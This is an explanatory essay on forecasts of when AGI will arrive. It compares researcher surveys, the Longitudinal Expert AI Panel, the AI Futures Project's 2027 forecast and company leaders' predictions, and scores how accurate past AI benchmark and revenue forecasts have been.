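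Because the sample is narrow, the famous cluster of predictions about twenty years ahead is ambiguous. Kruel's interviewees gave a median date of 2035 when they spoke in 2011 and 2012, which was 23 or 24 years away. Kurzweil's 2029 was 17 years away in 2012. If a group of people who knew each other all expected AI in the early 2030s, and most of them said so around 2010, their predictions would cluster at about twenty years even if none of them favored that distance. People who simply favor twenty years will keep moving their dates later, while people who believe in the early 2030s will keep the same dates.

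Telling these apart would require many predictions spread evenly over many decades. Most of the 65 were made within a single twenty-year period, and only three, by Moravec and Waltz, come from the two decades after 1971.

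## When do forecasters expect AGI now?

At the end of 2026, published forecasts for AGI and closely related milestones range from 2027 to 2116. The earliest dates come from small groups that revised their views in November 2026, and the latest come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Forecasters | When they answered | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
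| Sentinel, a forecasting group | By November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, covering non-physical work | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Experts on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

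### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI venues four times since 2016. Its *FAQ* describes the 2023 method. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published in any of six venues, and 15 percent took part. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to reply. The team assigned most questions at random, so similar groups of people answered different versions.

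| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier but stayed in the next century. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date had moved one year earlier while the full automation date had moved 28 years later. These opposite shifts suggest that respondents had no settled idea of when machines would outdo people at everything.

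Their expectations about particular tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry and writing a song that could pass for a Taylor Swift hit. On average, the expected dates moved one year earlier. Respondents expected most of these tasks within a decade, so the dates had less room to move, but the 13-year shift for HLMI still looks large by comparison. Of the 18 tasks also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. The typical respondent in 2023 seems to have become much more impressed by AI in general without expecting any given task much sooner.

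Small changes in wording also produce big changes in the dates. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 50 percent chance of existing. According to Adamczewski, their median answer was 20 years. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within a fixed number of years. Their median answer was 30 percent for 20 years and reached 50 percent only for 40 years. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the wording must have caused most of the difference. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the two versions gave waits of 17 and 34 years, or dates of roughly 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 blends the two.

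The gap between HLMI and full automation is larger still. Among people who estimated chances for fixed periods, the median estimates were 50 percent for HLMI within 40 years and only 10 percent for full automation within 50 years. Respondents probably don't already have a date in mind, and work one out from whatever the question makes them think of, whether that is "every task" or the particular jobs they have just been asked about.

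Averaging respondents' probability curves gives later dates for full automation than taking the median answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the 2016 survey, reports that the median respondent gave full automation a 50 percent chance within 100 years, or by 2116, while the averaged curves reached 50 percent in 2136. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the same version of the question had fallen to 70 years, or 2093.

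The press has mostly reported the HLMI dates. Grace's team also led with the HLMI figure when it first released the 2022 results, in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), and admitted that the figure "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation. Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers to both questions and got a median of 2073, with a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement, and has very low confidence in using medians instead of averages. So 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, and a poor estimate of what researchers think.

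Adamczewski's figures for the spread of opinion are more useful than a single date, because the respondents disagreed too much for one date to represent them. A quarter gave less than a 1 percent chance of full automation, in this combined sense, by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60 percent.

Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers who are optimistic about the field may also be overrepresented among those who answer surveys. The evidence from AI Impacts points slightly the other way. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given an earlier date. This check can't rule out every bias, because 85 percent of those invited did not take part. But a selection effect would have to be very large to matter as much as the choice between "tasks" and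 "occupations", which changes the answer by about 70 years.

Grace's team ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a reward of $1 million each. The median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, found by its AI, in the same month as the survey results.

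### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel new questions every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of arrival before 2100, with a median date of 2047.

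Without the assumption, the experts' estimates of the chance of AGI come to roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. Reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore overstates the panel's confidence. Saying that the panel dismissed the idea of AGI soon would be equally misleading, since a 20 percent chance within 13 years is substantial.

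Panellists forecast whether, and when, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not when it would exist. The institute needs a rule like this to decide which forecasts were right, and a panel vote can do that even if no test could.

The drawback is that panellists must also forecast each other's opinions. A panellist who expects a system to meet the definition in 2040, but thinks colleagues will argue about a few difficult occupations until 2045, should answer 2045. The dates may therefore be somewhat later than the panel's expectations for the technology itself, or earlier if panellists expect their colleagues to be too easily impressed.

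The first wave, in summer 2025, included a similar question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average expert predicted that 23 percent would choose "rapid". In *Introducing LEAP*, the institute presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and a reader objected that the result looked "quite significantly misreported".

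The reader was right, because a predicted share of a vote is different from a probability of winning it. Someone who is sure that a candidate will get 40 percent of the vote in a two-way race gives that candidate almost no chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist could be certain that 23 percent of colleagues would choose "rapid" and that most would choose something else. The institute later reworded its report, but the misreading also appears in a blog post by the former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

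Critics also complained that even the "slow" description involved a lot of progress, including household robots that could make coffee and AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panellists who expected less had no option that matched their view. One of the report's authors replied that they could still choose "slow" as the best match, which is fair, but it means that someone who voted for "slow" could have expected almost no progress.

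For the eighth wave's question about AGI, forecasters gave the probability that a majority will agree. The 80 percent is therefore a probability rather than a vote share, though it applies to the outcome of a vote and not to AGI itself.

The panel became more impressed by AI during the nine months between the two waves. Both times, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that ranks a "technology of the decade" below a "technology of the century". Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent. Superforecasters changed more, with their most common choice moving from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by spring 2026.

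### The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that they all now expected a SAR in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028, defining AGI as AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50 percent.

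The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then used several simple methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
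| Extend the trend in how much AI helps staff, by their own estimates | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much extra help each gain in general capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating |

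Most of these methods are conservative in one respect, because they leave out any further speed-up as AI takes over more of the research. To include it, Lifland and colleagues used their own computer model, which simulates many possible futures with different values for things that nobody knows precisely. They kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and in those the median date for a SAR was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates became later, because this ruled out many of the futures with the fastest growth.

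February 2027 is the least trustworthy of these dates. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4 percent, so the filter relies on a small and unusual group of simulations. Either the world happens to resemble that group or the model is wrong about 2026, in which case it may also be wrong about 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and found some candidates, but reached no strong conclusion. They wrote the analysis quickly and warned that it might contain mistakes.

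The simpler methods agree fairly closely, but they aren't independent. They draw heavily on evidence about one company, Anthropic, and some of that evidence is employees' guesses about how much AI speeds up their work. Lifland and colleagues concede that these guesses may be too high. If the speed-up estimates are wrong, several of the dates will be wrong together.

The forecast assumes no "substantial" slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause, or at least slow down, because they think nobody is ready to make a SAR safe. If companies do slow down and 2027 ends without a SAR, the forecast will have been neither right nor wrong. People may then disagree about whether the slowdown was "substantial", so it would help to settle in advance what would count.

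### Sentinel and the company leaders

Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to a November 2026 Nextgov/FCW article titled "I was seriously wrong".

Wladawsky-Berger reports that in 2025 the leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Amodei predicted 2026 or 2027, which leaves about a year, and Legg gives even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

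AI companies have a financial reason to predict AGI soon, because investors will pay more for a company that is about to build it. But salesmanship is a weaker explanation for such dates than it was in 2025, because two groups with no AI products to sell have now arrived at similar ones. It still has some force, because outsiders depend partly on what the companies choose to tell them.

### Why the dates differ

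Differences in definition explain some of the spread. A SAR only has to do AI research, so it should come before AI that can do every office job. But Lifland and colleagues also forecast the broader milestone, and gave it roughly even odds by the end of 2027. They defined it as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In one way that is harder to meet than the panel's standard, which only requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional. But the panel's AGI must also cover every mainly non-physical occupation and be on sale at a reasonable price, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. Even if these extra requirements took five years to meet, the two forecasts would be more than 15 years apart.

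In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while the panel gave AGI a 50% chance by 2050 at the earliest. The definitions don't explain this difference, because HLMI includes physical work and the panel's AGI does not, so HLMI should take longer. The difference must come from something else, such as who answered or how the question was worded.

The age of the surveys matters more. The AI researchers answered in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much useful work. The panel answered in spring 2026, before OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem and METR published its estimate. Sentinel revised its forecast by three years, and the panel might have revised its dates too if the institute had asked again in November.

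The AI Impacts surveys give some idea of how far the panel might move. The biggest change in the HLMI date between two of those surveys was a 13-year drop after ChatGPT. A shift of the same size would move the panel's median from 2050 to 2037, still about ten years later than the AI Futures Project's.

Forecasters still disagree when they answer the same question at the same time, with the same definition and access to the same news. In the panel's first wave, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent.

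The central dispute about AGI is what happens after AI becomes very good at software. In the panel's eighth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028. That is quite an aggressive forecast, but the same group put AGI 19 years later, in 2047.

Kokotajlo expects the remaining progress to take much less time. In April 2026, he estimated that AI could replace a company's programmers once it reached an 80 percent time horizon of one year, and that time horizons were doubling every four months. If a working year is about 2,000 hours, getting there from eight hours takes eight doublings, or a little under three years. Combined with the superforecasters' date of 2028 for eight-hour tasks, his estimates imply that AI could replace a company's programmers by about 2031.

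A forecaster who reaches 2047 from the same starting point has to think that the trend will slow down, that long software tasks are a poor guide to real jobs, or that automating software won't quickly automate everything else. Each of these views has some merit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and that it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. Faster programming does little to shorten that wait.

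Many AI researchers have doubted that progress would accelerate sharply even after machines could do everything. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance within 30 years. The median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, think there is a good chance that a SAR and an AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything will both arrive within about a year.

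Forecasters in the pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had similar doubts. They gave only an 18 percent chance that, if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, six years of AI progress would soon fit into two, or three times the normal pace. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice the normal pace, and would not be surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The outcome these forecasters thought unlikely may therefore be fairly close already, at least at one company.

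Researchers' views also seem to vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know something that academics don't, since they use the newest models first. Alternatively, people who already expected explosive growth may have been keener to work at those companies, or researchers may have adopted their colleagues' views after joining. Interviews with 25 people can't separate these explanations.

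## How accurate have recent forecasts of AI progress been?

Nobody can yet check most forecasts of AGI, because the predicted dates haven't arrived. But the same kinds of people have also predicted test scores, revenues and other signs of AI progress a few months or years ahead, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed since 2021. Forecasters mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while the leaders of AI companies mostly expected it to improve faster than it did.

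### How to score a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been good, since about one in ten such events should happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10 percent of the things they call 10 percent likely happen, about 80 percent of the things they call 80 percent likely happen, and so on. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on a third of days, someone who forecasts a 33 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

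The Brier score reflects both calibration and usefulness. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that GPT-4.5, then the best AI model in their forecasting test, scored 0.101 and that superforecasters did modestly better. Scores are only comparable on the same questions, because some are much easier than others.

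One question in a 2022 tournament concerned MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Superforecasters gave a probability of 9.3 percent to the result that AI went on to reach, and domain experts gave it 21.4 percent. Treated as a yes-or-no question, it scores like this:

| Forecasters | Probability | Brier score, given that it happened | Brier score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
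| Superforecasters | 9.3% | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Domain experts | 21.4% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Both groups did badly, though the experts did better than the superforecasters. This doesn't prove that the experts had the better probability. If the true chance was 10 percent, the superforecasters were right and unlucky. The experts' probability was 2.3 times the superforecasters', and that ratio measures how strongly the result favours the experts. A reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress would now have reason to put the odds at about 70 to 30 in the experts' favour, and to want results from more questions.

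### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, and forecasting closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next two or three years and some about the year 2100. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, so it rewarded participants both for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

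By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives these probabilities for what AI in fact achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
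| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the four results multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' to 1 in 500. These figures make the forecasts look worse than they were, because multiplying assumes the results were independent, and the same improvement in language models lay behind all four. Anyone who underrated that improvement was bound to miss on all of them, so the table is closer to a record of one large surprise than of four separate ones.

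The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast of the 2024 cost was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency of experts to be optimistic about their own fields.

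Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the medians were still at best slightly better than predicting no change, and no better than extending the trend.

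The "no change" rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, explains why such a record offers little reassurance. If a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says zero every year will have a better record for about 50 years than one who correctly says 2 percent. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, their yearly penalties add up to nearly the same total, 1.00 for the forecaster who said zero and 0.98 for the one who said 2 percent. AGI, if it comes, will be an event of this type, so a good record from years when little happened is weak evidence that a forecaster will predict it.

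### Earlier contests

The participants in 2022 already had evidence that forecasters could underestimate AI progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks, or standard tests, over the next four years. On one of them, MATH, the best model at the time solved about 7 percent of the problems. Cotra and Kelsey Piper recount on their blog Planned Obsolescence that the professional forecasters who took part expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The best model got 50 percent. On MMLU, another of the benchmarks, the forecasters expected 57 percent, and the result was 68 percent.

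Steinhardt had thought these forecasts too optimistic. He had been particularly surprised that the forecasters expected AI to pass 50 percent on MATH by 2025, but AI did so three years early. His impression was that most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did. However, the forecasters somewhat overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition models could withstand deliberately doctored pictures.

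Steinhardt then made good forecasts of his own for the following year. For MATH, the 2023 result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to a result that low or lower. For MMLU, it fell at the 66th. He may have been lucky, since there were only two questions, but the results suggest that a specialist who has just been badly wrong can adjust. Many superforecasters adjusted less. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning against underestimating AI, but the group still gave the eventual MATH result less than one chance in ten.

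Surveys of researchers show a more mixed pattern. Cotra and Piper found that respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey were reasonably well calibrated overall, but that AI had advanced faster than they expected in language and programming and more slowly in robotics and game-playing. The respondents in 2022 did worse. They expected AI to need years to write a high-school history essay, but it could do so within months.

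### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the coming year. An unrepresentative group of 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results, describes them as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If enthusiasm for AI leads people to overestimate its progress, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

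| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: computer security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
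| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents forecast benchmark results well. Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Respondents greatly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Many expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken it from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold.

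They also expected AI to worry the public much more than it did. Epoch AI's writer compares this to economists' common complaint that technologists overrate the importance of their own technology.

Respondents also answered three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but forecasting a test score is clearly easier than forecasting a model's effects on the world, partly because forecasters can extend a trend line.

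### Forecasts for 2026

Even the benchmark forecasts for 2026 have been too low. In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts came closer but still underestimated it.

Todd himself expected faster progress than most forecasters, but AI improved even faster than he predicted on two benchmarks. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at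 the end of 2026. According to Todd's figures, it passed $100 billion in July of that year.

Some recent forecasts went out of date almost immediately. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to Todd, AI had reached three hours in April. METR added a stronger Anthropic model to its measurements on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so most panellists probably answered without knowing about it.

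Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He had also tended to treat a two-point gain on a benchmark as the same size of step anywhere on the scale, but he now thinks that going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent.

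This review is limited because Todd had argued in public that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. His examples are also not independent, since a stronger model raises several scores and revenue at the same time. But he had written down many of the numbers beforehand, and he reports that his own revenue forecast may turn out too high. He also reports that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

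### A famous problem in mathematics

The largest forecasting error on record is in original mathematics. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey.

If the median researcher thought a solution was about equally likely to come in any year, a median of 2054 would still imply roughly a 4 percent chance of one by September 2026. The solution was therefore about as surprising as the Olympiad gold medal. Researchers may also have given the question little thought, since their dates shift easily with the wording.

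People who deliberately forecast AI did somewhat better, though not well. In 2025, the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. Todd gave 7 percent for December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such a result. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

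On the forecasting platform Metaculus (2024), the median forecast for a similar question was December 2035, from only 17 people. They may still be about right, because that question requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, which can take years in mathematics.

### Deadlines that company leaders set

Company leaders are the main group to have predicted faster progress than occurred. People have often repeated their best-known deadlines in firmer or vaguer terms than the leaders used, so the original wording matters.

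In April 2024 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, told an interviewer that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning around the end of 2025 (Morris 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In the same interview he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it "probably next year, within two years", that is, by April 2026 (Otago Daily Times, *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year*). Both dates passed without such AI. In November 2026, about a year after the first date, even the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the earliest, still placed AI of this kind in the future.

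In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents may join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own. Because he wrote "may", no outcome could strictly prove the forecast wrong. General-purpose agents, such as those that book a trip or fill in a spreadsheet, struggled to find users that year. Coding agents did far better, and by the end of the year they had changed how at least some software companies worked. The forecast was roughly right for programmers but wrong for most other office workers.

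In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He made the first prediction, which had a deadline of September 2025, without that hedge. He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all code, he was wrong by a wide margin. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that AI wrote about 20 to 40 percent of code in most businesses other than Anthropic. The article gave his deadline as six to nine months instead of three to six.

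Amodei may have meant only Anthropic's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked that generous reading seven months after the prediction and concluded that it was still false. By late January, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to another article in Fortune (2026). If Cherny was right, the forecast, read this way, came true between one and four months late. That same month, Amodei made a new forecast that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all software engineering, a period that ends in January 2027.

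AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts all three of these as misses. The website had settled five forecasts by August 2026 and counted only one as correct, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The site sets out to collect the loudest predictions, which are usually extreme, so its success rate of one in five may understate the accuracy of AI forecasts in general.

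Todd is kinder to the company leaders. He thinks anyone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. Amodei's forecast fits that rule if we read it as being about Anthropic. But the rule is less helpful over longer periods. If a leader says in late 2026 that AGI is two years away, multiplying that by one to three gives a date between late 2028 and late 2032.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

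*AI 2027* made unusually many checkable predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June, but it didn't reach $500 billion until October. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts gives the pace for this prediction as 0.44.

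Overall, they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was surprisingly slow. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that agents would look impressive but struggle to win ordinary users.

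Some of the grades depend on what counts as the prediction. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as the central forecast from the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group published, because that curve contained an error. The speedup that AI gives to AI research also fell behind the forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup.

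The grade rose during the year. A preliminary update in July put the pace at about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 percent. By then, valuations had risen from far below trend to roughly on trend, and revenue was even further ahead. In the scenario, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

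The forecasters graded their own work, but they published the spreadsheet. In February they also chose an average of 58 to 66 percent over another method that would have given a more favorable 75 to 84 percent. Lifland's median was years later than the scenario's date, so progress slightly slower than in *AI 2027* may well be faster than he expected.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, counting from April 2025, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly. With August's range of 70 to 90 percent, and without that adjustment, the period would begin between March and October 2027. These dates all assume that the scenario is right about what comes next. Its most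 disputed claim, that AI systems doing research will then make progress explode, is still untested, because the evidence so far covers only its account of steadily improving products and growing companies.

### What do good benchmark forecasts show about AGI dates?

There is only weak evidence for trusting someone's AGI date because they have been right about AI recently. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no set of resolved AGI forecasts for checking anyone's calibration, so short-run forecasting records have to be used instead.

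The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament with their views on the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants were no more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. These results concern risk rather than the date of AGI, but in the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at forecasting 2025.

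Skill at forecasting over short periods may not carry over to long ones. Sempere gives the example of the rule that things will change more slowly than people think, which is useful for questions about next month but may be quite wrong for questions about the next decade. Forecasters often can't say where their intuitions come from, so they may not notice when they apply one to a period it doesn't suit.

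Another reason is that people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil could expect scores to rise as fast as Lifland expects and still think they are a poor guide to whether AI can do real jobs. The problems in RE-Bench, for instance, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things going on at once. Even a long run of correct benchmark forecasts couldn't settle that disagreement. Revenue, which has exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts, is somewhat better evidence because customers pay for work they find useful.

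The recent forecasting errors therefore weaken the case for some late AGI dates much more than others. Someone who predicted AGI in 2060 because they thought machines were decades away from original mathematics has lost their main reason and should choose an earlier date. They have much less reason to change it if they chose 2060 because most work is messy, physical or dependent on other people.

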